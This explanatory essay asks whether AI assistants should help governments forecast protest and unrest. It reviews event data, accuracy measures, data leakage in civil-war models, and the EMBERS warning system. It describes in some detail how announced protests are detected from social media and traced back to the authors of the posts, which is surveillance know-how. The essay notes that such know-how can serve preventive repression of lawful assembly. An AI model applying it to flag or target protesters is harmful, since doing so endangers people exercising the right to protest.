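# Should AI assistants help governments forecast protest and political unrest?

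## What unrest forecasts are and why they serve two purposes

Unrest forecasting means estimating where and when people will protest, strike, block roads or riot. Governments, aid agencies, companies and academic researchers make these forecasts using news reports, social media posts, economic figures and records of past events. Their methods range from an analyst's judgement to statistical models that produce new probabilities every day. They can now also use AI assistants, which are general-purpose language models such as Claude or ChatGPT that answer requests, write code and carry out tasks.

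Suppose a forecast gives a district a 60% chance of a large protest next week. A mediator could arrange talks between the organisers and the local government before then. An aid agency could send food and medicine early in case the protest closes a road. Some agencies already act on warnings this uncertain. Howson's *Rethinking anticipatory action in conflict situations* describes the Start Fund, a shared pool of emergency money whose committee typically decides within 72 hours whether to pay out on an alert about, for example, election tension. If the crisis never comes, the agency can return what it has not spent. The district's traffic office could plan diversions, and may have a duty to, since the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 on the right of peaceful assembly* (2020) lists redirecting traffic among the steps authorities may need to take so that an assembly can go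 ahead. A security service could station officers and ambulances nearby, but it could also close the square or detain the organisers the night before.

*Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators* (Muthiah, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes one component of EMBERS, an automatic forecasting system for Latin America and the Middle East. It lists travel warnings, police preparedness, freight routing and the ranking of citizens' grievances as uses for protest forecasts. The same forecast can be used to protect people from violence or avert a crisis, which is usually called early warning, or it can be used for repression.

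### Protest, riot and armed conflict

Forecasts of "unrest" or "instability" may refer to quite different events. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), which records political violence and demonstrations worldwide, gives working definitions in its codebook. A protest is a public gathering of three or more people who do not themselves use violence, even if others use violence against them. A riot is an event in which three or more demonstrators, or a mob, fight, throw rocks or destroy property, and the category includes communal violence between crowds. A battle is a violent clash between two organised armed groups, with no minimum number of deaths.

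Organisations distinguish protests from riots in different ways. ACLED classes blocking a road with barricades or burning tyres as a violent demonstration, which it counts as a riot. But the UN Human Rights Committee holds that disrupting traffic does not amount to violence, and that isolated violent acts by some participants do not make the whole assembly violent. A model trained on ACLED's riot records may therefore be partly predicting gatherings that international law protects as peaceful, and an official who sees only a 60% riot risk cannot know this.

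Armed conflict is another forecasting target, and a system built for it can be useless for protest. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes a tool that forecasts battles, explosions and attacks on civilians for every province in the world, in four-week periods, but does not forecast protests or riots. A province with a forecast of zero could therefore still have weekly protests. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022) point out in *When the Levee Breaks* that nearly all conflict models put unarmed uprisings in the same category as complete calm.

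They also built models for both kinds of uprising, by country and year. On AUC, a measure explained below on which 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, their best models reached 97.8% for armed conflict and 82.9% for unarmed conflict. An argument they cite from the economist Timur Kuran may explain the gap. Kuran argues that people under a repressive government hide what they think, so nobody, including the people themselves, knows how many would join a revolt once it began. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari do not accept that this makes uprisings unpredictable in principle, and 82.9% is well above guessing. But a government should not expect a model that does well on civil war to do as well on street protest.

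The two targets are connected because some wars begin with protests. In *Predicting armed conflict using protest data*, Rød, Hegre and Leis (2023) found that adding protest data substantially improved forecasts of armed conflict in Africa. But most protests never escalate, and they also found that models that took account of repression, political institutions and economic development did better than models that treated all protests alike. An early-warning project can therefore have a good reason to collect data on peaceful marches, but its users can still be mistaken if they treat each march as a step towards war.

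### Forecasting events and flagging people

The 60% figure is an event forecast, which gives a probability (or sometimes a count) for a place and a period without naming any individual. Person flagging marks named or identifiable people as likely to protest or cause trouble. The difference affects what a state may lawfully do. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, authorities may detain someone to keep them from an assembly only in the most exceptional cases, when there is proof that this person intends to commit or incite violence there and other measures would clearly fail. An event forecast cannot provide that proof because it gives only a probability for a district.

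In practice the two can be close, because of where protest forecasts come from. Muthiah and colleagues examined 288 protests and found that 225 had been announced in advance and only 49 were clearly spontaneous. Their system therefore searches news articles, tweets, Facebook event pages and mailing lists for phrases about planned protests, works out the intended date and city, and issues a warning. One example, dated 11 May 2014, predicts a protest in Caracas on 17 May. The warning contains no names, but a user who holds the posts behind such a warning can look up who wrote them.

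Repression can also be divided by whether it comes before or after people mobilise. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) defines preventive repression as what governments do to reduce the risk that opposition groups will threaten their power, including stopping them from organising. Responsive repression comes after people have mobilised, when the state beats or arrests protesters. A forecast can assist both, but it is most useful to a government that wants to act first. Preventive repression also tends to be less visible. Dragu and Lupu associate it with mass surveillance and censorship, and associate responsive repression with the most violent abuses. They ask what we should conclude about a country where no protesters are shot because there are no protests.

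### Event data and its gaps

Most forecasting models learn from event data, which list protests and attacks by date and place. ACLED's researchers compile their database by hand from sources in more than 75 languages and publish it weekly. GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) uses software to extract events from the news. Both databases are incomplete.

Some gaps in the data come from how events are defined. ACLED leaves out strikes unless a demonstration accompanies them, so a model trained on its protest records will not predict a general strike in which everyone stays at home. Press coverage also distorts the data. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that ACLED under-records events in countries with little media access, and that GDELT generates several rows for a single news event, so counting rows greatly overstates activity.

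Many events are also recorded late. In *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) downloaded ACLED's African records every Sunday for eleven months to see when each event first appeared. At the end of June 2024, the database held 445 events for the week of 17 June. By December, it held 870 for that week. A model that treated the first count as complete would have missed nearly half of that week's recorded events. More than half of all events appear within two weeks, and deadly ones appear sooner, but reports from politically restrictive countries tend to come later. A forecast that relies on last week's count is therefore likely to be least accurate in the countries where protesting is most dangerous.

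Earlier research cited by Razakason and colleagues found that newspapers favour cities, and reports from remote areas often name only the district or province. A comparison with military reports from Afghanistan found press-based records fairly reliable by district but much less so at finer scales. The databases also contain some events that never happened. Omissions are probably the worst of these problems for an early-warning team, because an area that looks quiet on the map may simply have no reporters.

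### How to read an accuracy figure

*From Seasonality to Semantics*, a recent study from Bolivia, uses nearly every common measure of accuracy. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026) built a system that combines seasonal patterns with the content of news headlines to estimate, for each of the next seven days, the chance that social conflict will block any of six main road routes. They tested it on 1,762 days between August 2021 and June 2026.

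The base rate is how often the event happens in the places and periods in question. In Bolivia it was roughly 40 days in 100, so a forecast of 60% meant that a day was about one and a half times as risky as usual. In a district that sees one large protest every two years, the same forecast would be far above the usual risk.

To act on a probability, a user has to choose a threshold above which it counts as a warning. Precision is then the share of warnings that the event follows, and recall is the share of events that a warning precedes. With the threshold at 39%, the Bolivian system caught 78% of roadblock days one day ahead, and 51% of its warnings were correct. Over 100 days, 40 of them with roadblocks, that makes about 61 warnings, of which 31 come true. At a threshold of 60%, recall falls to 20% and precision rises to 66%: about 12 warnings, of which 8 come true, and 32 roadblock days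 that arrive unannounced. (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti chose the 39% threshold using the test results themselves, so a live user should expect to do a little worse.)

The right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which differs greatly between uses of a forecast. An aid agency can return unspent money after a false alarm, but someone the police detained because of one cannot recover the lost time.

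When an event is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. If riots occur in 10 of every 1,000 district-weeks, and a system predicts 8 of them but also raises false alarms in a tenth of the other 990, then 99 of its 107 warnings will be false.

AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, without using a warning threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random case where the event happened than to a random case where it did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Bolivian system scored 0.677 one day ahead, so it would order such a pair correctly about 68 times in 100. The imaginary riot system would score higher, at about 0.85, yet more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. Users can infer little from an AUC about how a system will perform in practice unless they also know the base rate.

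The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, and lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the protest happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. In Bolivia, forecasting 40% every day would have scored about 0.24. The system scored 0.220 one day ahead, which is less than 10% better. A method can also rank risk well but give poor probabilities. A standard statistical method that used only the past record of roadblocks ranked the next day's risk better than the full system, with an AUC of 0.704, but its probabilities were too extreme to trust.

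Lead time is the interval between the warning and the event. Longer lead times are more useful, but forecasts usually become less accurate further ahead. At seven days, the Bolivian system's AUC was down to 0.578. Muthiah and colleagues report an average lead time of 4.08 days for their protest warnings. With that much notice, an agency that needs 72 hours to approve funding would have about one day left to deliver anything.

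Scores on any of these measures are seldom directly comparable between systems, because systems differ in what they count and how far ahead they look. *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found considerable variation in such basic parameters. Scores can also mislead when people act on a forecast. If mediators settle the dispute, or if police round up the organisers, the protest does not take place and the warning counts as a false alarm either way.

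### What an AI assistant can contribute

An AI assistant can help with this work in at least six ways, only one of which is forecasting in the ordinary sense.

- It can give the probability itself, in answer to a question about a certain city next week.
- It can write the forecasting code, which downloads event data, fits a model and computes the scores described above.
- It can sort posts or reports into data. The Bolivian system used a small language model to score each headline as a confirmed roadblock, an announced march or roadblock, a strike or union demand, or none of these. Tom Hart, writing in *The Journal of Intelligence, Conflict, and Warfare*, reports that ACLED, under pressure from costs and shrinking access to sources, has adopted automated tagging and some AI as well.
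- It can summarise intelligence, for instance by condensing a week of informants' reports into a page on who is angry and what they plan.
- It can draft a proposal for a tool, such as the specification or sales pitch for a monitoring system that others will build.
- It can advise on the response: where to send mediators, which streets to keep open, or whom to arrest.

The Bolivian project sorted some 900,000 headlines, which would take a person reading one every ten seconds more than a year of full-time work. Much the same procedure would be person flagging if the input were social media posts and the output a list of accounts that had announced a march. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti built their system for logistics and write that nobody should use it to criminalise protest, but their warning does not bind whoever runs the code.

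The developer of an AI assistant has somewhat more control. It can train the model to refuse certain requests and publish a usage policy, which sets out what people may use its models for. But it usually knows little about who is asking, and a mediator and a security service may well type the same words. Which of these six kinds of help should a developer allow, and for whom?

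## Tests on past data: how well statistical models predict unrest

Most of the evidence on the accuracy of unrest forecasts comes from tests on past data. A researcher takes, for example, two decades of records, fits a model to the earlier years (the training set), and compares its predictions for the last few years (the test set) with what happened. The training years come first because a model trained on data from 2012 could pick up consequences of the 2009 events it was supposed to predict.

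A stricter version repeats the exercise day by day. In their Bolivian test, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti refitted their system each day on data up to the day before, so it used only information a user would have had at the time.

The resulting score means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple baseline. The usual baseline is "same as last year", which predicts unrest wherever there was unrest the year before. It takes almost no effort, and it does well on civil wars because they tend to last. Another baseline is "never", which always predicts calm. If an event happens in 6% of cases, this baseline is right 94% of the time but useless, because it misses every event.

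Researchers who test a model on past data already know what happened and can accidentally let that knowledge into the model. Systems that publish forecasts before the event, covered in the next section, avoid this weakness.

### Country-by-year models before 2025

*Forecasting Social Unrest* (2021) describes the International Monetary Fund's model, which the economists Redl and Hlatshwayo built to estimate the chance of unrest in a country in the following year. They measured unrest using press reports and considered more than 340 economic, social and political indicators as possible predictors. Their models use decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether food prices rose by more than a certain amount.

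The IMF model's balanced accuracy was about 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unrest cases and the share of quiet cases that a model classifies correctly. A model that always predicted calm would score 50%, because it would get every quiet case right and every unrest case wrong. The IMF model therefore did better than guessing, but its error rate, averaged over the two groups, was still roughly one in three.

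Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti report that, apart from earlier unrest, the most robust predictors were food price inflation and mobile phone penetration. Predicting from earlier unrest is a version of assuming that this year will be like last year. Food prices are more useful to an aid agency because it can do something about them. But an annual forecast for a whole country doesn't show which city to go to, or in which month.

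Political scientists had meanwhile tried to predict larger events. In *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2017) compared four explanations of why major nonviolent uprisings begin. In grievance theories, the cause is hardship and injustice. In modernisation theory, it is the social changes that come with economic development. According to resource mobilisation theory, people need organisations, money and networks before they can act on a grievance. According to the political opportunity approach, they rise up when the regime looks open or vulnerable. Chenoweth and Ulfelder turned each theory into a short list of measurable conditions and tested how well each list predicted uprisings in data they had not used to fit the model.

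Political opportunity did best, and grievances and resources had some predictive value. Chenoweth and Ulfelder then combined the strongest variables from all four lists to forecast the uprisings of 2011 and 2012, with mixed results. They concluded that researchers should pay more attention to what people choose to do and less to background conditions. If they are right, forecasting will be harder, because background conditions are much easier to measure than people's choices.

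### Armed and unarmed uprisings compared

The 2022 study by Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari tested whether better algorithms would improve predictions. Its data cover 2,065 country-years, with 1995–2008 used for training and 2009–2012 for testing. A campaign counted only if it had at least 1,000 participants, lasted at least a week, and demanded something as large as a change of regime, so a march about wages would not count, whatever its size.

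They compared eight algorithms. The simplest was logistic regression, a decades-old method that gives each predictor a single weight. Others included random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees, and a small neural network. Five ensembles averaged the eight sets of probabilities, one with equal weights and four with fitted weights. Each method was tried with three sets of predictors:

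- slow-moving conditions only, such as population, income, democracy, human rights and ethnic and religious divisions
- the same conditions plus yearly counts of political events that software had extracted from the news
- the same conditions plus whether the country had a campaign in the previous year, as a benchmark

Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari's best models without the previous year's outcome reached the AUCs given earlier, 97.8% for armed and 82.9% for unarmed conflict. Chenoweth and Ulfelder's best had been about 75%, but on a harder task. They forecast the onset of uprisings, whereas Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari forecast whether a campaign would be under way, including one that had already started. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari note that their event counts may sometimes just reflect a conflict already in progress. The 82.9% is also the best of many combinations scored on the same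 test years, so some of it is probably luck.

Unarmed uprisings were harder to predict partly because they were rarer. They occurred in 6% of country-years, against 15.4% for armed campaigns, so the models had fewer examples to learn from. The choice of algorithm does not explain the gap, because predictions of unarmed conflict were worse across the methods. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari suspect the problem lies in the predictors, which come from a young literature on nonviolent resistance. They also distinguish between slow-moving risks, the political disputes that raise those risks, and the trigger that finally brings people out. Yearly datasets have no variable for a trigger such as Mohamed Bouazizi setting himself on fire in Tunisia.

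A model with an AUC in the eighties can still miss most of the campaigns in a region, as the Arab Spring shows. Seven countries in the Middle East and North Africa had an unarmed campaign in 2011 and enough data for a forecast. The paper's comparison uses the gradient boosting model, which gave Morocco a 97.5% chance of a campaign and Egypt 50.7%. Tunisia, Bahrain, Jordan, Iran and Syria each got 0.3% or less. A user who acted on anything above 10% would have had two warnings for the region, both correct, and no warning about Tunisia, where the uprisings began.

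Some errors came from the records. The model also gave Egypt a high probability for 2012, which counts as a false alarm because the database has one campaign ending in 2011 and another starting in 2013. Egyptians were protesting against military rule between those two campaigns.

Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari ask whether a dictator could use such a model to crush an opposition before it rises. They answer that the concern does not yet directly apply, because the model identifies no causes and suggests no interventions. This is not very reassuring, because a government can arrest well-known opponents in a year that a model marks as dangerous without knowing what causes unrest. A better reason not to worry about this particular model is that it would have given five of those seven governments no warning.

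### When the answers leak into the training data

The IMF model and the 2022 study both used complex algorithms, and by then several papers had reported that such methods predicted civil war far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) checked this claim in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

Data leakage happens when a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, which makes its score too high. Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight types. A researcher may have no separate test set, prepare the training and test data together, choose predictors by looking at the test results, or leave duplicate records in both sets. A predictor may reveal the outcome, as when a model "predicts" high blood pressure from the fact that a patient takes drugs for it. The test data may be older than the training data,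 come from the same people or places, or be an unrepresentative sample. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields.

A review of civil war prediction narrowed 124 papers to the 12 that predicted civil war, had a separate test set, and had published all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and those four were the only ones that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression.

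The earliest of the four, by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), shows how it can happen. Their test data had gaps in more than 95% of entries, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. Statisticians often fill such gaps with estimates. But the 2022 version of the re-analysis, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, explains that the software filled these gaps using the training and test data together, including the column that recorded whether a war had broken out. A missing figure for agricultural exports in a war year could therefore get a value typical of war years. War and peace cases overlapped heavily on this variable in the original figures but separated cleanly in the filled-in ones, so a random forest could use it to tell them apart.

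Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with invented data. When they deleted values and filled the gaps in the same way, the model appeared more accurate the more values they deleted.

Two later papers, by Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019), reused the filled-in dataset. The table gives AUCs from the re-analysis, first with the original procedure and then with the leak removed.

| Study | Best complex model, with leak | Best logistic model, with leak | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic model, corrected |
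|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

In the fourth paper, some predictors were stand-ins for the outcome, and the advantage disappeared there too. All four papers appeared in leading political science journals, and according to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found the errors just by reading them. A government that buys a forecasting system without seeing its code and data is in a worse position than those journals' reviewers were.

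Small test sets are another problem. One of the 12 papers, by Blair and Sambanis (2020), had only 11 outbreaks of civil war in its test data. It reported an AUC of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95. The test is too small to show whether the model is excellent or mediocre. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

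The 2022 study, which also found that tree-based methods beat logistic regression, came out after the period that Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari kept their test years separate and left out cases with missing data, so they probably avoided the fault described above. However, some of their most influential predictors, such as population and ethnic and religious divisions, barely change from year to year. Together these nearly identify a country, so a flexible model can learn that a certain country is usually at war and keep predicting war there. This is legitimate if the user wants forecasts for the same countries. It would also explain why the model did so well on long wars and so badly on Tunisia.

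### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

None of those tests extends beyond 2020. Newer evaluations use richer data and shorter periods, but they still show a large difference between how well models predict armed violence and how well they predict protest.

*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares a neural network called HydraNet with a "no change" forecast of armed violence over 36 test months. For violence involving a state, HydraNet had an AUC of 0.943 against 0.70 for no change, and an average precision of 0.447 against 0.28. Average precision summarises how often warnings are correct as the user lowers the threshold to catch more events. Guessing scores about the base rate, and a perfect forecast scores 1. HydraNet ranked places by risk far better than the no-change forecast, but many of its warnings would still have been wrong, even with an AUC above 0.94. Its Brier score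 was no better, at 0.012 against a rounded 0.01 for no change.

For attacks on civilians, average precision more than doubled, from a baseline of 0.08 to 0.191. The improvement would be valuable to anyone planning how to protect civilians, but 0.191 is still low.

The Bolivian roadblock study deals more directly with protest but found much smaller gains. News headlines alone did little or no better than chance at most lead times, with AUCs between 0.44 and 0.51. Adding them to a model of seasonal patterns reduced the error at every lead time from one to seven days, but Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti themselves class the effect as small. Their fullest version, which also scored each headline for its relevance to roadblocks, beat logistic regression by a statistically significant margin at one and two days ahead, but not at three to seven. At a week ahead, the method that used only the past record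 of roadblocks ranked days better than their preferred system, with an AUC of 0.606 against 0.578.

A further check used the longest calm spell in the record, 41 days in late 2024. The average next-day probability was 39.5% for days without roadblocks and 48.3% for days with them. The difference is in the right direction, but it is so small that a freight company would struggle to plan around it.

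*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) reports a better result for the 2024 uprising. Its best model explained 64.6% of the variation in protest activity in data kept out of training, while a random forest explained 52.0%. But the data cover a single short, explosive episode, and signals are much stronger when a model tracks an uprising already under way than when it predicts the next one. The researchers also chose the final predictors by hand, saying the original ones overlapped too much, and this raised the test score from 60.6% to 64.6%. If they looked at test scores while choosing, this would be one of the forms of leakage described above.

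*Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) casts doubt on the value of background conditions for predicting how large a conflict will become. The study grouped about a million ACLED events from 1997 to 2024 into chains of related activity. An algorithm then used background indicators to sort the conflicts into three types: major unrest, local conflicts, and sporadic or spillover events. Knowing a conflict's type either made predictions of its eventual size worse or made no difference. This is consistent with the finding that population or human rights help to predict whether there will be a conflict at all, but it suggests that such indicators are unlikely to help a mediator tell which local disputes will become large.

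Recent tests support the modest claim that models can identify some days or places where protest is more likely, and much of that ability comes from the record of past unrest. I would be suspicious of any vendor who claims an AUC of 0.95 for protests and cannot show how a simple baseline did on the same data.

### What a warning is worth when unrest is rare

False alarms far outnumbered correct warnings in the earlier riot example, and the harm they do depends on who acts on the warnings. Over 1,000 district-weeks, 20 of them with unrest, a system with 80% recall that raised false alarms in 10% of quiet weeks would give 16 correct warnings and 98 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would still be 85%, far above the IMF model's 66%.

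| | Unrest | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No warning | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system catches 80% of the 20 weeks with unrest, or 16, and wrongly flags 10% of the 980 quiet weeks, or 98. Only 16 of its 114 warnings are correct, a precision of 14%. Because quiet weeks outnumber weeks with unrest by 49 to 1, even a small error rate among them can produce more false warnings than correct ones. For half of the warnings to be right, the system would have to cut its false alarms from 98 to 16 without missing any more unrest. If it were 66% accurate on both unrest and quiet weeks, it would give about 13 correct warnings and 333 false ones, a precision of under 4%.

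A warning that is right 14% of the time can be very useful to a mediator, because a week chosen at random has only a 2% chance of unrest. A team that followed every warning would make 114 visits instead of 1,000 and would still be present for 16 of the 20 weeks with unrest. It would lose some time and money on the other 98 visits, but might make contacts that help later.

The same 14% means that when police arrest someone because of a warning, the district would probably have stayed quiet anyway. If police detained ten organisers after each warning, they would detain 1,140 people, 980 of them in weeks when no unrest was coming. Even in the other 16 weeks, the unrest might have been a peaceful march.

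The police might never discover the error. If they made arrests after all 114 warnings, at least 98 of the weeks would be quiet, and a commander could credit the arrests for every quiet week. To find out how many warnings were false, the police would have to make no arrests after some warnings and see whether unrest followed.

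## Forecasts issued in advance and scored afterwards

A forecast issued before the event and left unchanged avoids most of the faults of tests on past data. Leakage is almost impossible, because nobody knows the outcome yet. The forecaster cannot try many versions of a model and report the one that happens to fit the test years. The forecaster also has to use the data available that day, when some reports have not arrived and software may break, whereas researchers who test on past data usually have records that others have since completed and corrected.

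A forecast issued in advance can still be scored unfairly, because someone has to decide what counts as a protest and how close a warning must come to count as correct. A lenient rule can make a poor system look good. EMBERS, the system described earlier that searched for planned protests, illustrates both the strengths and the problems of this approach.

### How EMBERS produced a warning

The EMBERS system forecast unrest in ten Latin American countries from November 2012. A partnership of universities and companies centred on Virginia Tech built it with funding from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) explains that the system emailed each warning to IARPA and to MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, and that the date of the email counted as the date of the forecast. MITRE's analysts compiled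 a monthly list of protests from newspaper reports, without the involvement of the people who built EMBERS.

The inputs included tweets, news sites, blogs, Facebook event pages, exchange rates, event data from GDELT and a similar database called ICEWS, and the number of people using Tor, a network that hides a user's location and identity. By early 2014 the system was taking in about 15 gigabytes of data and issuing about 40 warnings a day. Software first identified the language of each message, converted words such as "tomorrow" into calendar dates and worked out which place the message was about. Only about 5% of tweets carried coordinates, and these came disproportionately from richer people with smartphones, so the software also used place names in the text and in user profiles.

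Five models then made separate predictions:

- The planned-protest model looked for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It ignored tweets that fewer than 20 people had retweeted.
- The volume model counted protest-related words in each day's tweets and news. It combined the counts with exchange rates, Tor use and event data in a logistic regression that discards uninformative predictors.
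- Dynamic query expansion began with a few words such as "protest" and "march", found tweets containing them, added other words that stood out in those tweets, and repeated this until the list settled. In 2014 it picked up Venezuelan protests about a shortage of toilet paper, which a fixed list of keywords would probably have missed.
- The cascades model followed topics as they spread from one Twitter user to that user's followers. It used the size and duration of these chains to estimate the chance of a protest the next day.
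- The baseline model used none of this. It took combinations of place, cause, group and weekday that had appeared at least twice in MITRE's last three months of records, and predicted them again two weeks ahead.

A final stage merged the results. It dropped any warning that matched an earlier one in place, cause, group and date, and combined warnings that differed only in date if they were no more than two days apart. It filled in missing details from past frequencies. When a model produced an unlikely combination of details, the software could replace the city with a nearby one where such protests had been more common. It then estimated how good each remaining warning would be and suppressed those below a threshold.

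*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that analysts in several branches of the US government used the threshold in different ways. Some wanted as many warnings as possible and sifted them by hand. Others studied one country and wanted only the most reliable warnings.

Each warning gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest (such as teachers, farmers or the general population), the reason, whether the protest would be violent, and a probability. Later versions added a summary in English. One summary forecast a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014 by people in the business sector, and listed the opposition leader Leopoldo López among the "major players". An audit trail also let analysts open the individual messages behind a warning. The system forecast events, but the information it gave analysts went some way towards person flagging. López was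 already famous, so naming him revealed little, but the same software could just as easily have picked out an unknown organiser's name from a local article.

### How warnings were matched to protests

A warning could match a protest only if both were in the same country, the predicted and actual dates were within seven days of each other, and the warning came before the newspaper report. A stricter version also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 km of each other. Each warning could match at most one protest, and an algorithm chose the pairings with the highest total quality.

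The warning had to precede the newspaper's report of the protest, but not the protest itself. An email sent on Tuesday evening about a march that afternoon could therefore count if the paper covered the march on Wednesday. Lead time also ran from the warning to the report, so it overstates how much notice a user had, probably by about a day in most cases.

The quality score was the sum of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

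quality = date score + location score + event-type score + population score

The date score was 1 − min(*d*, 7)/7, where *d* is the error in days. The location score gave a third of a point each for the right country, state and city. The event-type score similarly gave partial credit for the right cause and for correctly predicting whether the protest was violent. The population score was 1 for the right group and 0 otherwise. If EMBERS predicted that teachers would protest peacefully about wages in Caracas on 17 May, and nurses did so on 19 May instead, the date score would be 1 − 2/7, or 0.71, the location and event-type scores would be 1 each, and the population score would be 0. The total of 2.71 out of 4 is reasonable for a traffic planner but less so for a mediator, because the forecast would have led the mediator to arrange a meeting with the wrong union.

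### The scores

Ramakrishnan and colleagues report results for one month around the start of 2014, with a precision (the share of warnings that matched a protest) of 0.69, a recall (the share of protests that had a warning) of 0.82, a mean quality of 3.11 and a mean lead time of 8.88 days. Results varied a lot between countries. In Brazil, EMBERS warned of every protest on MITRE's list, but fewer than half of its warnings matched a listed protest. In Colombia, 94% of its warnings matched a protest, but 41% of protests had no warning.

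IARPA had set targets for the end of each of the first three years, and the four-year review compares them with the results.

| Measure | Month 12, target / result | Month 24, target / result | Month 36, target / result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Quality, out of 4 | 3.0 / 2.57 | 3.25 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.4 |
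| Lead time, days | 1 / 3.89 | 3 / 7.54 | 7 / 9.76 |

EMBERS easily beat the lead-time targets but missed the quality target every year. Between months 12 and 24, precision rose sharply and recall fell, as one would expect if the system suppressed more warnings.

The precision of 0.87 is much higher than the 14% in the earlier example of rare unrest, mainly because protest is common in these ten countries, with hundreds of recorded events a month. Where people protest almost daily, nearly any warning will fall within seven days of a protest. Precision alone therefore cannot show how much predictive skill EMBERS had.

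Comparisons with a simple method are more informative. Ramakrishnan and colleagues built a "base-rate" forecaster that issued warnings at the same rate as protests had occurred over the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality under the lenient matching rules, and about 1.0 higher when the predicted and actual locations also had to be within 300 km of each other. In 2013 it produced almost twice as many warnings that were right in every detail as the base-rate forecaster did. So EMBERS had skill, mostly in getting the details right. It is unclear how its precision compared with the base-rate forecaster's, because the paper leaves out the detailed results for lack of space.

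The baseline model, which only repeated recent history, had a mean quality score of 3.0. The four models that used tweets, news or economic data scored no higher, ranging from 2.76 to 3.0. They were still worth running because they predicted different protests, and the merged system had higher recall than any one model was likely to reach.

### Most protests are announced

Much of EMBERS's success is due to protests being planned in advance. In their study of planned protests, Muthiah and colleagues found that, where protest is lawful, more than 75% of protests are planned, organised or announced in advance. Protesting takes time and effort and is more likely to work when many people come, so organisers have to tell people when and where to gather.

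Much of the skill in forecasting protest is therefore in finding and reading announcements. The planned-protest model searched news and blogs for 112 phrases and tweets for 156. A phrase could match even with other words between its terms, so "plan protest" would match "The students are planning a couple big protests tomorrow". The software would read "on Friday" in a tweet of 10 June 2014 as 13 June, and it interpreted dates correctly just over 80% of the time. Places were harder to identify because one article may mention several. For a report on clashes around Caracas, the candidates were the city, two neighbouring municipalities and a Colombian town that shares its name with a Caracas district. The model correctly selected Caracas, but with a confidence of only 0.42.

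Most protests are announced, but a system may not find the announcements. In March 2014 this model caught 51% of protests across the ten countries, with a precision of 0.73. It caught 69% in Venezuela, 27% in Mexico and 3% in El Salvador. Muthiah and colleagues think the model did badly in smaller countries because fewer people there used social media.

The share among all protests may also be lower than 75%. The researchers sampled 288 events from the protests in their own study, which came from newspapers, and newspapers tend to cover large protests, which are more likely to be organised. Where organisers risk arrest, they have a reason to use private channels or give very short notice, because the police could learn from a public announcement where to go. EMBERS should do worse in such countries, unless its users can also read private messages.

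A small team could build something similar. The planned-protest detector took three months to develop, and its builders estimate that maintaining it takes a quarter of a software engineer's time. Most of their effort went into phrase lists, date rules and place names in several languages. An AI assistant can now handle these with much less preparation.

### What removing social media cost

A government that wants protest forecasts may say it needs to monitor social media. The four-year review tested that claim by running EMBERS with only one kind of source at a time. The figures below are percentage changes from the full system's scores.

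| Sources used | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Twitter and Facebook | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |
| Social media only | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |

Without Twitter and Facebook, EMBERS issued warnings that were earlier, more detailed and much more often correct, but it caught a third fewer protests. A recall of 0.80, for example, would fall to about 0.54. Precision cannot exceed 1, so the 79% rise in precision is possible only if the full system started at 0.56 or below. The full system reached 0.87 in month 36, so the test must have used a different period or a different threshold for suppressing warnings.

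The March 2014 results for the planned-protest model are consistent with this. The model caught 35% of protests using news and blogs, 15% using Twitter and 3% using Facebook. It caught 51% using all three, so the sources overlapped very little. Lead time was 4.57 days for news and blogs, 2.82 for Twitter and 2.44 for Facebook. Precision was highest for Twitter, at 0.97, probably because the model ignored tweets that few people had shared.

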